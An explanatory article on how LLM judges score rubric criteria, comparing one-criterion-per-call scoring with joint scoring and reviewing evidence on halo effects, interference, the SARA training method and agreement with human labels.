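# Scoring each rubric criterion in its own judge call

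## What does it mean to score each criterion in its own judge call?

Developers of large language models often have to grade text that has no single correct form, such as medical advice, an essay or a research summary. Exact matching against an answer key does not work on such text, so they have a second language model, the judge, grade it using a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Each criterion describes something a response should do or avoid, and usually has a weight, a number for how much it matters. The judge's answer on one criterion is called a verdict. Most verdicts are binary (met or not met), but some are levels on a scale.

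Many rubrics are written for a single question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, with 7.5 criteria on average. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. Two have a weight of 5, one for applying the right formula and one for recommending about 150 mEq. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has a weight of 4, and failing to mention the risk of overcorrection has a weight of −1.

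A judge can score those seven criteria in one call, meaning one prompt and one reply, or in seven calls with one criterion each. The second option, called separate scoring, is a common default. Its defenders argue that it stops the verdict on one criterion from influencing the verdict on the next.

### From verdicts to a training signal

When a rubric serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, a program has to turn the verdicts into one number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula:

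reward = (sum of the weights of all met criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Take a question about treating an infection, with three criteria:

- names the correct first-line drug (weight 5)
- gives the dose and duration (weight 3)
- advises stopping the drug as soon as symptoms ease (weight −4)

A response names the right drug, leaves out the dose and tells the patient to stop early. It meets the first and third criteria, so its reward is (5 − 4) ÷ (5 + 3) = 1/8. A response that met the first two and avoided the third would get 1.

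Methods differ in how they handle negative weights. Under the plain formula, a response that met only the third criterion would get −1/2. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. If a rubric has only negative weights, the score starts at 1 and falls with each violation. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights in training. They word each pitfall criterion so that a response meets it by avoiding the pitfall ("avoids misinformation"), give it a positive weight and divide the total by the sum of all weights.

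Negative weights also make the judge's task easier to get wrong. On the third criterion above, the correct verdict for a response that contains the bad advice is "met". A judge that rates the response as a whole would answer "not met" and cancel the penalty.

Most training studies on this subject use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model in training writes several responses to the same prompt, called a response group. Each group has 16 responses in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and eight in those of Zhang and colleagues. Each response gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as described in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026). Training then makes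 responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose four responses to the infection question all name the drug and omit the dose, and two of them add the bad advice. The rewards are 5/8, 5/8, 1/8 and 1/8, with a mean of 3/8 and a standard deviation of 1/4, so the training signals are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the judge overlooks the bad advice both times, all four responses get 5/8 and the group produces no training signal. An error that shifts every reward in the group by the same amount cancels out, so training depends on whether the verdicts accurately reflect the differences within a group.

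### Three ways to divide a rubric into calls

In separate scoring, each call contains the whole conversation, the whole response and one criterion. For the infection rubric, the first of three calls would look roughly like this:

```
[conversation and full response]

Criterion: Names the correct first-line drug.

Explain your judgment, then answer true or false.
```

Each judge call includes the whole response but only one criterion, and it leaves out the verdicts on the other criteria.

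Joint scoring puts the whole rubric in one call and still requires a verdict on each criterion:

```
[conversation and full response]

Criteria:
1. Names the correct first-line drug.
2. Gives the dose and duration.
3. Advises stopping the drug as soon as symptoms ease.

For each number, explain your judgment, then answer true or false.
```

When a judge scores several criteria in one call, it writes its second verdict with the first already in its context. This can lead to interference, a change in one verdict caused by the other criteria in the call.

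Small batches lie in between. With at most four criteria per call, a rubric of eleven needs three calls, and the second might be:

```
[conversation and full response]

Criteria:
5. [text]
6. [text]
7. [text]
8. [text]

For each number, answer true or false.
```

Batching limits how many criteria can interfere with one another, but it groups them by number rather than by how closely they are related. If one batch ends with criterion 4, criteria 4 and 5 are scored in separate calls even if they are closely related.

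Real prompts are longer than these skeletons, and switching from one arrangement to another tends to change more than the number of criteria. Zhang and colleagues' one-criterion prompt includes several worked examples, including two on how to treat undesirable behaviour. Their all-criteria prompt states the same rules more briefly, with fewer examples, and requires a different output format. If the two prompts produce different verdicts, these other changes could be part of the reason.

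A failed call can also lose more verdicts in joint scoring, where one reply covers every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three inexpensive judges in both modes on 1,021 responses and other texts, which required 5,003 verdicts. In separate scoring, one judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed on nine calls and lost nine verdicts. In joint scoring, it failed on five calls but lost 24 verdicts. Both losses are tiny relative to the total, but with a long rubric, one broken joint reply can leave a response with no score.

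### A single overall score is something else

A judge can also see all the criteria in one call and return a single number for the whole response. Unlike joint scoring, which also needs only one call, this method produces no verdicts on individual criteria, and the judge weighs the criteria itself instead of leaving that to a formula.

In the best-known comparison involving that method, Gunjal and colleagues trained models with "explicit aggregation", in which the judge evaluates each criterion independently and a weighted sum gives the reward, and with "implicit aggregation", in which the judge sees the full rubric and returns a rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall. This result cannot settle whether criteria are better judged apart or together, because neither method is joint scoring and the two differ in what the judge sees, what it returns and whether it applies the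 weights. Gunjal and colleagues point to their hand-set weights, which they describe as potentially brittle, as a possible explanation.

The heart-medicine study by Ahmadi and colleagues shows how much the formula alone can matter. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each of those rewards and tested it on 500 heart-related prompts. Accuracy was 0.412 with implicit aggregation and 0.396 with explicit aggregation, a difference well within the margin of error. They then kept the judge scoring one criterion at a time but changed the formula to give extra reward for high scores on long rubrics. Accuracy rose to 0.502, a gain several times the difference between implicit and explicit aggregation.

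Terminology varies between papers. *Autorubric*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, uses "holistic" for a rubric that yields one overall score. *Decision Models*, by the same two researchers, uses it for joint scoring, where every criterion still gets its own verdict. Zhang and colleagues call separate scoring "independent" and joint scoring "batched". Anyone comparing results across papers has to check what the judge returned.

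### Who uses which

Zhang and colleagues surveyed earlier work and describe separate scoring, with an explanation followed by a binary verdict, as a common configuration for open-ended tasks, and they use it as their reference setting. Their prompt has the same wording as the grader prompt OpenAI published with HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The judge receives the conversation and one rubric item, and returns an explanation and a true-or-false field. If an item has several parts, all of them must hold. If it lists examples after "such as", the response need not include them all. If it describes undesirable behaviour, the judge must report whether the behaviour occurs, not whether the response is good.

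*Autorubric* implements the same choice in software. With N judges and M criteria, it makes N × M calls per response, all at the same time. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 5,586 verdicts when they used two judges to grade three research systems on 65 questions with 931 criteria in total. They give three reasons for scoring criteria separately. Doing so reduces the risk that the judge mixes up distinct qualities or lets a general impression make all the scores more alike (the halo effect), lets researchers measure reliability for each criterion, and shows developers which requirements a system fails. Only the first is a reason to use separate calls, since joint scoring also returns a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. *Autorubric* relies on earlier studies to support that reason.

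Ahmadi and colleagues query their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, once per criterion during training. The judge returns a binary decision with a short justification. Each update uses six responses to one prompt, so a ten-criterion rubric requires 60 judge calls per update. A training run lasted about 26 hours, most of it spent on judging, even though the group rented a fast external service for the judge.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) put at most four criteria in each request, which they say is purely for efficiency. HealthBench rubrics average 11.5 criteria in their data, so a typical response needs about three calls instead of the eleven or twelve needed to score each criterion separately. Their experiments compare formulas for combining verdicts and use the same judge set-up throughout, so they don't show whether scoring four criteria in a call produces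 different verdicts from scoring one.

In the *Decision Models* study, Rao and Callison-Burch scored criteria both separately and together, but kept separate scoring as the primary method. They cited the halo effect, which psychologists have documented in human raters since 1920. It is reasonable to start by assuming that the effect also occurs in language models, but models differ from human raters, so how far the finding carries over needs to be tested.

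Separate scoring is meant to produce verdicts that each depend only on the response and one criterion, not on earlier verdicts. If the judge's mistakes were also independent of one another, they would partly cancel in the weighted sum, but a judge that misreads a response can misread it again in every call. The direct evidence on accuracy is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found joint scoring less accurate in seven of eight settings, while Rao and Callison-Burch found the two modes within five points of each other in 16 of 27 comparisons. Separate scoring also costs more, 1.23 to 1.82 times as much in the latter study. Some criteria may also be hard to judge without seeing the others. Lv and colleagues give the example of a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer, which should apply mainly when the response gives clinical advice; a judge that sees only the penalty may not know about that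 condition. The judge's strictness, meaning how much evidence it demands before it calls a criterion met, can also vary between separate calls.

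## Does seeing the other criteria change a judge's verdict?

Psychologists asked this question about people a century before anyone asked it about language models. Thorndike (1920) examined ratings of 137 aviation cadets. The raters were told to judge each quality independently, but their ratings of intelligence still correlated with their ratings of physique (0.51), leadership (0.58) and character (0.64). In ratings of teachers, scores for voice and intelligence also correlated (0.63). Thorndike attributed the error to the raters' general impressions of each person and called it a "halo".

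He also saw that a high correlation does not prove a halo effect. Intelligent cadets may really make better leaders, which raises the correlation without any rater error, while random mistakes lower it. To find out how much the rating procedure contributes to the correlation, researchers have to change the procedure and keep the people the same.

### Experiments with human raters

In *Experimental Manipulation of the Halo Effect* (Johnson and Vidulich, 1956), two groups of 18 people rated five well-known individuals on five traits. One group rated one individual per day on all five traits. The other rated all five individuals on one trait per day, and its ratings showed significantly less halo.

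Later researchers mostly failed to repeat this result. *The Effects of Halo Reduction Training on Individuals Varying in Cognitive Complexity* (Dandage, 1978) lists five other studies in which rating one trait at a time produced about as much halo as rating one person at a time. It also cites a 1974 experiment in which telling raters to consider each item independently did not reduce the halo, which is a reason to doubt that a similar line in a judge's prompt would do much.

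These experiments are an imperfect guide to separate judge calls, because a person who rates leadership on Tuesday still remembers Monday's ratings of intelligence, while a new judge call includes no earlier verdicts. A closer human parallel is to have different people rate each trait, as Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) did in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*. They had 2,000 student essays scored on four traits: development, organisation, voice and conventions. Each of four groups of 40 raters scored a different trait, and a fifth group of 40 scored all four.

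When each trait had its own raters, the correlations between the four traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 and averaged 0.54. When the same raters scored all four, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 and averaged 0.67, with an increase for every pair of traits. The raters who scored all four were slightly less consistent with one another on each trait. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and the all-traits group was older than most, but they found no significant differences in how often raters within each group agreed exactly. The results suggest that scoring traits together adds a modest halo effect, though the traits correlate substantially even when scored separately.

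### Early evidence from language models

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports that when a model scored several qualities of a text in one reply, its earlier scores anchored its later ones. Scoring each quality in a separate call prevents this anchoring.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, edited texts to damage one quality at a time and found that models also changed their scores for other qualities. This confusion doesn't require a second criterion in the prompt. A judge asked only "Is the text fluent?" can still mark a fluent text down because its facts are wrong.

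A judge can also overlook the meaning of a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by having a small language model reverse the meaning of the criterion, leaving the conversation and response unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs when the responses came from Gemma and 32.2% when they came from LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. If a judge misses changes to a criterion's own wording this often, removing the other criteria will not fix the problem.

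### Four tests for interference

The most detailed study of interference appeared in August 2026. A team at Peking University and Tencent, in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), started from a condition that an ideal judge would satisfy. Take a criterion r and any two lists of criteria, R and R′, that both contain it. For the same conversation and response:

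verdict on r when judged within R = verdict on r when judged within R′

Separate scoring is the special case in which the list contains only r. The team proposed four ways to test the condition:

- Expansion: judge a criterion alone, then with the rest of its rubric or a random subset of it.
- Subsetting: judge it in a small list, then in a larger list that includes the small one.
- Reordering: keep the same list and shuffle it.
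- Noise: add criteria from unrelated conversations.

The paper gives results for all of these except subsetting. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, the team used the same prompt template in both modes, with only one criterion in the list for separate scoring.

The experiments tested four open models on three datasets. The models were Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. HealthBench has binary verdicts and was capped at ten criteria per response. ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, has 7.5 criteria on average and a scale from 0 to 4. FLASK, which covers general instructions, has three fixed criteria and a scale from 1 to 5.

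On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 88.7% of criteria. Yet only 36% of responses received the same verdict on every criterion. These two figures look inconsistent, but they fit together. If each verdict has a 0.887 chance of staying the same, independently of the others, the chance that ten verdicts all stay the same is

0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

Some responses have fewer than ten criteria, which raises the expected share, so 36% is about what scattered changes would produce. The team's results for random subsets of the rubric confirm this:

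| Criteria in the call | Agreement per criterion | Full matches expected if changes are independent | Full matches observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.882 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.884 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

If the changes had been concentrated in a few difficult responses, far more responses would have matched in full. In the extreme case, where every verdict changed on 11.3% of equally long rubrics and none changed elsewhere, 88.7% of responses would have matched. The 36% figure therefore adds little to the 88.7% figure except that most rubrics are long enough to contain at least one changed verdict when about one in nine changes. The 36% figure is also imprecise, because the team set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing. That is only about 50 HealthBench conversations, so the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way.

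Judges were less consistent when they used a five-level scale. Qwen3-32B gave the same score with and without the other criteria on 72.0% of ResearchQA criteria and 70.1% of FLASK criteria. Exact agreement is harder with five levels than with two, so these figures do not necessarily mean that interference is stronger. But FLASK has only three criteria per response, so scores can change even when the rubric is short.

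### Does interference grow with the number of criteria?

According to earlier work described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, listing several criteria together inevitably causes "criteria entanglement", and longer lists create more opportunities for interference. The Peking University and Tencent team's results only partly support this.

The team measured how much a criterion's score on ResearchQA differed on average when the judge scored it alone and when it scored it with other criteria. For Qwen3-32B, the difference was 0.203 points with two criteria in the call, 0.335 with four and 0.362 with eight, so most of the increase came between two and four. The two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern with smaller differences, while Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.296 with two criteria and peaked at 0.374 with four.

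On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's agreement with its separately scored verdicts was 0.895 with two criteria per call and 0.884 with eight, so adding one other criterion changed almost as many verdicts as adding seven. Agreement fell more for the smaller judges, including from 0.797 to 0.733 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-32B, splitting a binary checklist into small batches would have recovered little of the consistency lost by scoring criteria together.

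ResearchQA also differs in how the changes are distributed. Qwen3-32B's agreement rate there was 0.760, so if its score changes had been independent, all eight criterion scores would have matched in 11% of responses. The actual figure was 21.6%, so the changes cluster in certain responses, perhaps because some answers are harder to place on a scale.

The team suggests that stronger models have partly learned to ignore irrelevant criteria. The HealthBench results support this, with agreement rising from 0.819 to 0.874 to 0.887 as the Qwen models get larger, but the ResearchQA results contradict it, with agreement falling from 0.774 to 0.768 to 0.720. None of the four judges is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those models.

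### How much of the change comes from the other criteria?

A verdict can change between two calls for reasons unrelated to the other criteria. The team reported that each model's verdicts agreed at least 98% of the time across repeated evaluations with different random seeds, and took this as evidence that the changes between modes were systematic.

How much this figure shows depends on how the model chose its words. The team states that all evaluations used greedy decoding, which means that the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). A random seed has no effect on that choice. If the repeated evaluations also used greedy decoding, the model would have been running the same calculation again, and near-perfect agreement would show only that the software is reproducible. A judge could be almost evenly split between "met" and "not met" and still give the same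 answer every time. A small change to the prompt might then tip it the other way. (The next section compares changes between modes with changes between plain reruns.)

The reordering and noise tests offer a better indication. For Qwen3-32B, the share of verdicts that stayed the same was:

| Change to the prompt | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one criterion to the full list | 0.887 | 0.720 | 0.701 |
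| Same list in a different order | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.703 |
| Unrelated criteria added | 0.892 | 0.726 | 0.694 |

Shuffling the list of criteria changes almost as many verdicts as switching from separate to joint scoring, even though shuffling adds no new information. Criteria from an unrelated conversation have a similar effect. This suggests that many of the verdicts are close calls that nearly any change to the prompt can reverse, and that the meaning of the other criteria matters less than the term "interference" implies.

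Reordering still changes what the judge has written before it reaches a given criterion, so it is not a neutral control. A better control would reword the instructions around a single criterion and count how many separate verdicts change. If about 11% changed on HealthBench, separate scoring would be no more stable than joint scoring, though for different reasons. The team did not run this test, but their results do show that joint verdicts depend on the order of the criteria, which cannot affect separate scoring.

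The team's worked example also shows that interference can differ from a halo. A FLASK task asked for the term that describes managing ethical issues through policies and programmes, and the response answered "business ethics management". Qwen3-14B gave it 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when scoring each criterion separately, and 4, 2 and 4 when scoring them jointly. Joint scoring moved the scores further apart, whereas a halo would have pulled them together. The factuality criterion asked for reliable evidence or a citation, and the response only mentioned consulting Wikipedia, so a human grader could defend either a 2 or a 3.

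### Where the judge's attention goes

A language model uses attention to combine information from earlier parts of the text. Each attention weight measures how much one position draws on another. The team used these weights to measure how much Qwen3-14B, acting as a joint judge on ten ResearchQA examples, drew on the other criteria and on the analyses already written as it analyzed each criterion.

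On average, 62.3% of the attention in an analysis went to that analysis's own text. Later analyses also drew on earlier ones, with 16.8% of the attention in the second going to the first. The wording of the other criteria received only about 1.8% per criterion. This is consistent with the anchoring that Stureborg and colleagues found, in which a judge's earlier output affects its later scores.

Attention weights show where information could have come from, but they don't show that it changed a verdict. Testing that would have required blocking attention to the earlier analyses and checking whether the joint verdicts moved back towards the separate ones. Ten examples from one model are also a small sample.

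### Training a joint judge to match its separate verdicts

The team then tried to remove interference by training. Their method, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), uses the judge's own behaviour in separate scoring as the target for joint scoring, so it needs no human labels or stronger model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge, called the student, grades a response against a shuffled list of criteria, sometimes with unrelated criteria added.
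2. A program divides the student's output into the analysis of each criterion and the remaining text, which consists of verdicts and formatting.
3. A second copy of the judge, called the teacher, receives each analysis in a prompt that contains only the matching criterion. It does not write a new analysis. At each token of the student's text, it calculates how probable every possible next token would be.
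4. The training algorithm compares those probabilities with the student's own, which the student calculated with the full list in view. It adjusts the student to reduce the difference.
5. For verdicts and formatting, the algorithm compares student and teacher with the full list in view for both. This stops the student from losing the required output format.
6. The teacher's weights move very slightly towards the student's, by a thousandth of the difference.

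Training reduces the sum of the step 4 difference and 0.4 times the step 5 difference. When the team left out step 5, within tens of training steps the model lost the ability to produce structured output. SARA changes the reasoning that leads to the verdict, so that the student writes about each criterion as though the others were absent. It never directly forces a joint verdict to equal the separate one.

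Training made the judges much more consistent on scaled scores. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-8B's agreement between separate and joint scoring rose from 0.774 to 0.914, and full matches rose from 22% to 59%. The gap between its separate and joint scores stayed at about 0.08 points whether the joint call contained two, four or eight criteria. In Qwen3-14B, the share of attention from the second analysis to the first fell from 16.8% to 4.8%. A version of that model trained only on ResearchQA also improved on FLASK, from 0.722 to 0.820, and slightly on HealthBench. But Qwen3-32B's agreement on HealthBench did not improve, going from 0.887 to 0.881.

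Training helped less when Qwen3-14B reasoned at length before answering. Its agreement on ResearchQA rose from 0.765 to 0.817 with extended reasoning, and from 0.768 to 0.900 without it. Extended reasoning often covers several criteria in one paragraph, which makes it hard to match each passage to a criterion. Before training, agreement was about the same in both modes, so reasoning for longer did not prevent interference.

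### When the separate verdict is the wrong one

SARA treats the separate verdict as the correct target. The paper concedes that separate verdicts can be wrong, that related criteria may supply useful context, and that its method does not distinguish helpful context from harmful interference.

They compared each judge's verdicts with those of a stronger judge, GPT-4.1. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts in joint scoring but only 72.9% in separate scoring. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.6% and 70.2%. The two larger models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often in separate scoring. SARA training made Qwen3-8B more consistent, but its joint agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's joint agreement rose to 75.5%. GPT-4.1 is fallible too, but these results are enough to show that a change caused by the other criteria is not always an error.

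Psychologists had a similar disagreement. Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946) contrasted two views of how people judge character. In the halo doctrine, a general impression blurs the separate traits, so a rater should judge each trait in isolation. In the other view, people must understand traits in relation to one another to see a person clearly. Choosing between separate and joint scoring raises the same issue wherever one criterion helps to explain another.

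### Halo in essay scores

The SARA tests count changed verdicts but do not measure whether scores become more alike. Sunkavalli (2026) measured this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit whose hypotheses and analysis he fixed before collecting the data. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on the five competencies of the national school-leaving exam. Each call scored all five competencies together and returned only the scores, with no explanation.

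Because good essays tend to do well on every competency, Sunkavalli first used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty. He then measured how strongly the differences between actual and predicted scores correlated across competencies. A positive correlation means that a judge's scores move together more than those three factors explain. The correlation averaged 0.264 across judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

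The human comparison came from trained raters' scores on two sets of English essays. The raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges' halo exceeded the pooled value by 0.116, just over the pre-registered threshold of 0.10. On that comparison, language models seemed to show more halo than trained humans.

The judges and humans had graded different essays on different scales, however. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the scores together. The result reversed:

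| English essay set | Judges' median halo (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher value. The humans' values had also risen, from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, only because the statistical model now included the judges' scores. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved. He notes that he added the check in response to a reviewer, after seeing the first result, and might not have added it if the original test had failed.

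This instability is an old problem. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a 1993 review by Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, argued that researchers had never managed to separate true halo (real relationships between traits) from illusory halo, and called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

Sunkavalli avoided some of these difficulties by comparing the same judges on the same essays. He had six inexpensive judges score 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with one call per competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the most direct evidence that separate calls reduce halo in language models, although he ran the test after the pre-registered study and treats it as exploratory. Some of the fall could also come from randomness in how the judges sampled their answers, because independent variation across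 five separate calls would weaken the correlations even if each judge's general impression of the essay had as much influence as before.

About half of the measured halo remained when the judge saw only one competency at a time. Some of what remained may be real similarity between the competencies that the statistical model failed to remove. The rest would be the kind of confusion Hu and colleagues described. The judge still reads the whole essay in every call, and its general impression of that essay can affect all five scores.

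## Which way agrees better with human labels?

When adding other criteria to a call changes a verdict, the change may be an improvement. Researchers can test whether joint scoring makes verdicts worse if they have human labels for individual criteria and a judge that scores the same texts in both modes. The main test of this kind is in an appendix to Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models*. The study is mainly about whether cheap classifiers, which score a whole rubric in one request and write no explanations, can replace language models as judges. Rao and Callison-Burch added joint scoring so that the language models would read each rubric the way the classifiers do.

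### Three judges on nine sets of texts

The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper tiers. The 1,021 texts came from seven public benchmarks and formed nine sets, or panels. People had labelled all 5,003 text-criterion pairs.

Two panels have only binary criteria. One is RiceChem, a set of answers to chemistry questions with labels from teaching assistants. The other is a sample of HealthBench replies, each with labels from two to five physicians. The other seven panels use scales of three to five levels for most criteria. Most of their labels are averages of several people's ratings, rounded to the nearest level. A verdict counts as accurate only if it matches the label exactly, so a judge that is one level off gets no credit.

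Both modes used the same criterion texts, order of answer options and model settings. The joint prompt also quoted the instructions from the separate prompt, so the two prompts were closer in wording than Zhang and colleagues' were. The table shows joint accuracy minus separate accuracy in percentage points, so a positive number means joint scoring was more accurate.

| Panel | Texts | Criteria per text | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
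|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 121 | 6.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench (health replies) | 200 | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| ELLIPSE (English learners' essays) | 258 | 6.0 | **+5.9** | **+6.1** | −1.5 |
| FED-Turn (single dialogue turns) | 75 | 8.0 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 25 | 10.0 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 90 | 4.0 | 0.0 | **−4.5** | +2.5 |
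| LFQA (long explanatory answers) | 120 | 3.0 | **−5.3** | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| USR-TC (replies in topical chats) | 72 | 5.0 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| USR-PC (replies in persona chats) | 60 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

To measure the uncertainty, Rao and Callison-Burch redrew the texts in each panel at random 10,000 times and recalculated each difference. They called a difference clear if the 95% interval excluded zero, which happened in the four cases in bold. They called the modes "at parity" if the 90% interval stayed within five points of zero, which happened in 16 cases. The other seven were inconclusive.

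Rao and Callison-Burch chose the generous five-point limit after the fact. Luna matched only 14.1% of the ELLIPSE labels in separate scoring, so a five-point change would be about a third of its accuracy. Parity therefore means that a large difference is unlikely, but smaller ones are still possible.

Of the 27 differences, 13 favour joint scoring, 11 favour separate scoring and three are zero, which is not what we would expect if interference consistently harmed joint scoring. DeepSeek's accuracy rose on both panels where another judge's clearly fell. Longer rubrics did not make joint scoring worse either. On the FED-Dialogue panel, which has ten criteria per text but only 25 texts, the differences were 0.0, −2.6 and +3.0.

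### How many of the four clear differences are real?

Anyone who makes 27 comparisons should expect some of them to look clear by chance. If the two modes were equally accurate everywhere and the comparisons were independent, about 1.35 of the 27 would still cross the 95% threshold, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

Rao and Callison-Burch used Holm's method to correct for making 27 comparisons. Each comparison has a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the modes were equally accurate. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 27, the next by 26 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05.

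Both ELLIPSE gains remain significant after correction. Luna's loss on LFQA has the third-smallest p-value, which is 0.070 after correction, just over the significance threshold. Gemini's loss on HelpSteer2 is not significant after correction, which multiplies its p-value of 0.021 by 24 and raises it to 0.50.

Other results support Luna's LFQA loss more strongly than the 0.070 does. Separate scoring was more accurate on 26 answers and joint scoring on seven, with the rest tied, and a test based on those counts remains significant after the correction. Luna's agreement with the labels also fell from 0.51 to 0.39 under joint scoring, on a measure that penalises larger misses more heavily. But Luna's accuracy on this panel also fell, by 3.1 points, when Rao and Callison-Burch kept separate scoring and only asked for more reasoning. Since two unrelated changes lowered its accuracy, the original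 separate run may have been somewhat lucky.

The ELLIPSE essays supply 1,548 of the 5,003 pairs in the combined panels, or 31%, so Luna's gain of 5.9 points on them adds about 1.8 points to its overall result.

| Judge | All nine panels (95% interval) | Without ELLIPSE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.8) |
| Gemini | +1.4 (+0.5 to +2.3) | −0.7 (−1.6 to +0.3) |
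| DeepSeek | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.4) | +1.2 (−0.1 to +2.5) |

Joint scoring looks slightly better for two judges when ELLIPSE is included, but without it those gains become small losses that could be due to chance. The right-hand column is the more useful guide for most rubrics. Outside the essays, joint scoring probably lowered these judges' accuracy by no more than two points on average, and it may not have lowered it at all.

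### What the human labels measure

All four clear differences fall on panels whose labels are a doubtful measure of the named criteria.

On ELLIPSE, the judges were much harsher than the human raters. On a five-level scale, Luna's separate scores averaged 1.28 levels below the labels and its joint scores 1.05 below. Gemini's averaged 0.77 below when scored separately and 0.67 below when scored jointly. When a judge is this harsh, becoming more lenient will make it match more labels even if it gets no better at telling strong essays from weak ones. The size of the gap also depends on how the labels were rounded. Two raters scored each essay, and 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up. Rounding them down would lower the average label by almost half a level and reduce the gap for Gemini's separate scores from 0.77 to about 0.30.

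On HelpSteer2, a predictor that gives every reply the same scores matches 60.0% of the labels, more than any of the three judges did in either mode. The "correctness" labels have a correlation of 0.94 with overall helpfulness. On LFQA, a predictor that uses only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matches 68.1% of the labels, about as many as the judges. A judge could therefore assess the named criteria better and still match fewer labels on these two panels.

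Human labels may also favour scoring all criteria in one call. If annotators who label every criterion show a halo effect, as Lai and colleagues' essay raters did, a judge with a similar halo will agree with them more often, and any reduction in halo from separate scoring will lower agreement. Agreement with such labels therefore cannot show whether a judge has avoided the halo effect.

The two binary panels are closer to the rubrics that developers use for training, and their labels don't need to be averaged onto a scale. Separate and joint scoring are at parity in all six comparisons on these panels, with differences from −0.9 to +2.2 points. RiceChem is the better test because it has 6.8 criteria per text, while the HealthBench sample has only two, so its criteria have little chance to interfere with each other. Two of the three judges were slightly more accurate on RiceChem when they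 scored the criteria jointly.

### Verdicts change more than accuracy does

The SARA experiments in the previous section did not show how many verdicts would change if a judge answered the same question again. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by resending the joint requests for 106 of the texts, which had 529 criteria in total. They also repeated the separate requests for the same texts eight days after the original run. The table shows how many verdicts changed in each case.

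| Judge | Same joint call, repeated | Separate call compared with joint call | Same separate call, eight days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 13.8% | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| Gemini | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.6% |

Repeating an identical joint call changed more than half as many verdicts as switching between joint and separate calls did. Gemini and DeepSeek changed their answers even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. (Luna's maker requires a temperature of 1.) Anyone who compares one separate run with one joint run and attributes every changed verdict to interference will greatly overestimate the effect of interference.

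Switching modes still changed more verdicts than a rerun did. The difference was 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek, and all three 95% intervals exclude zero.

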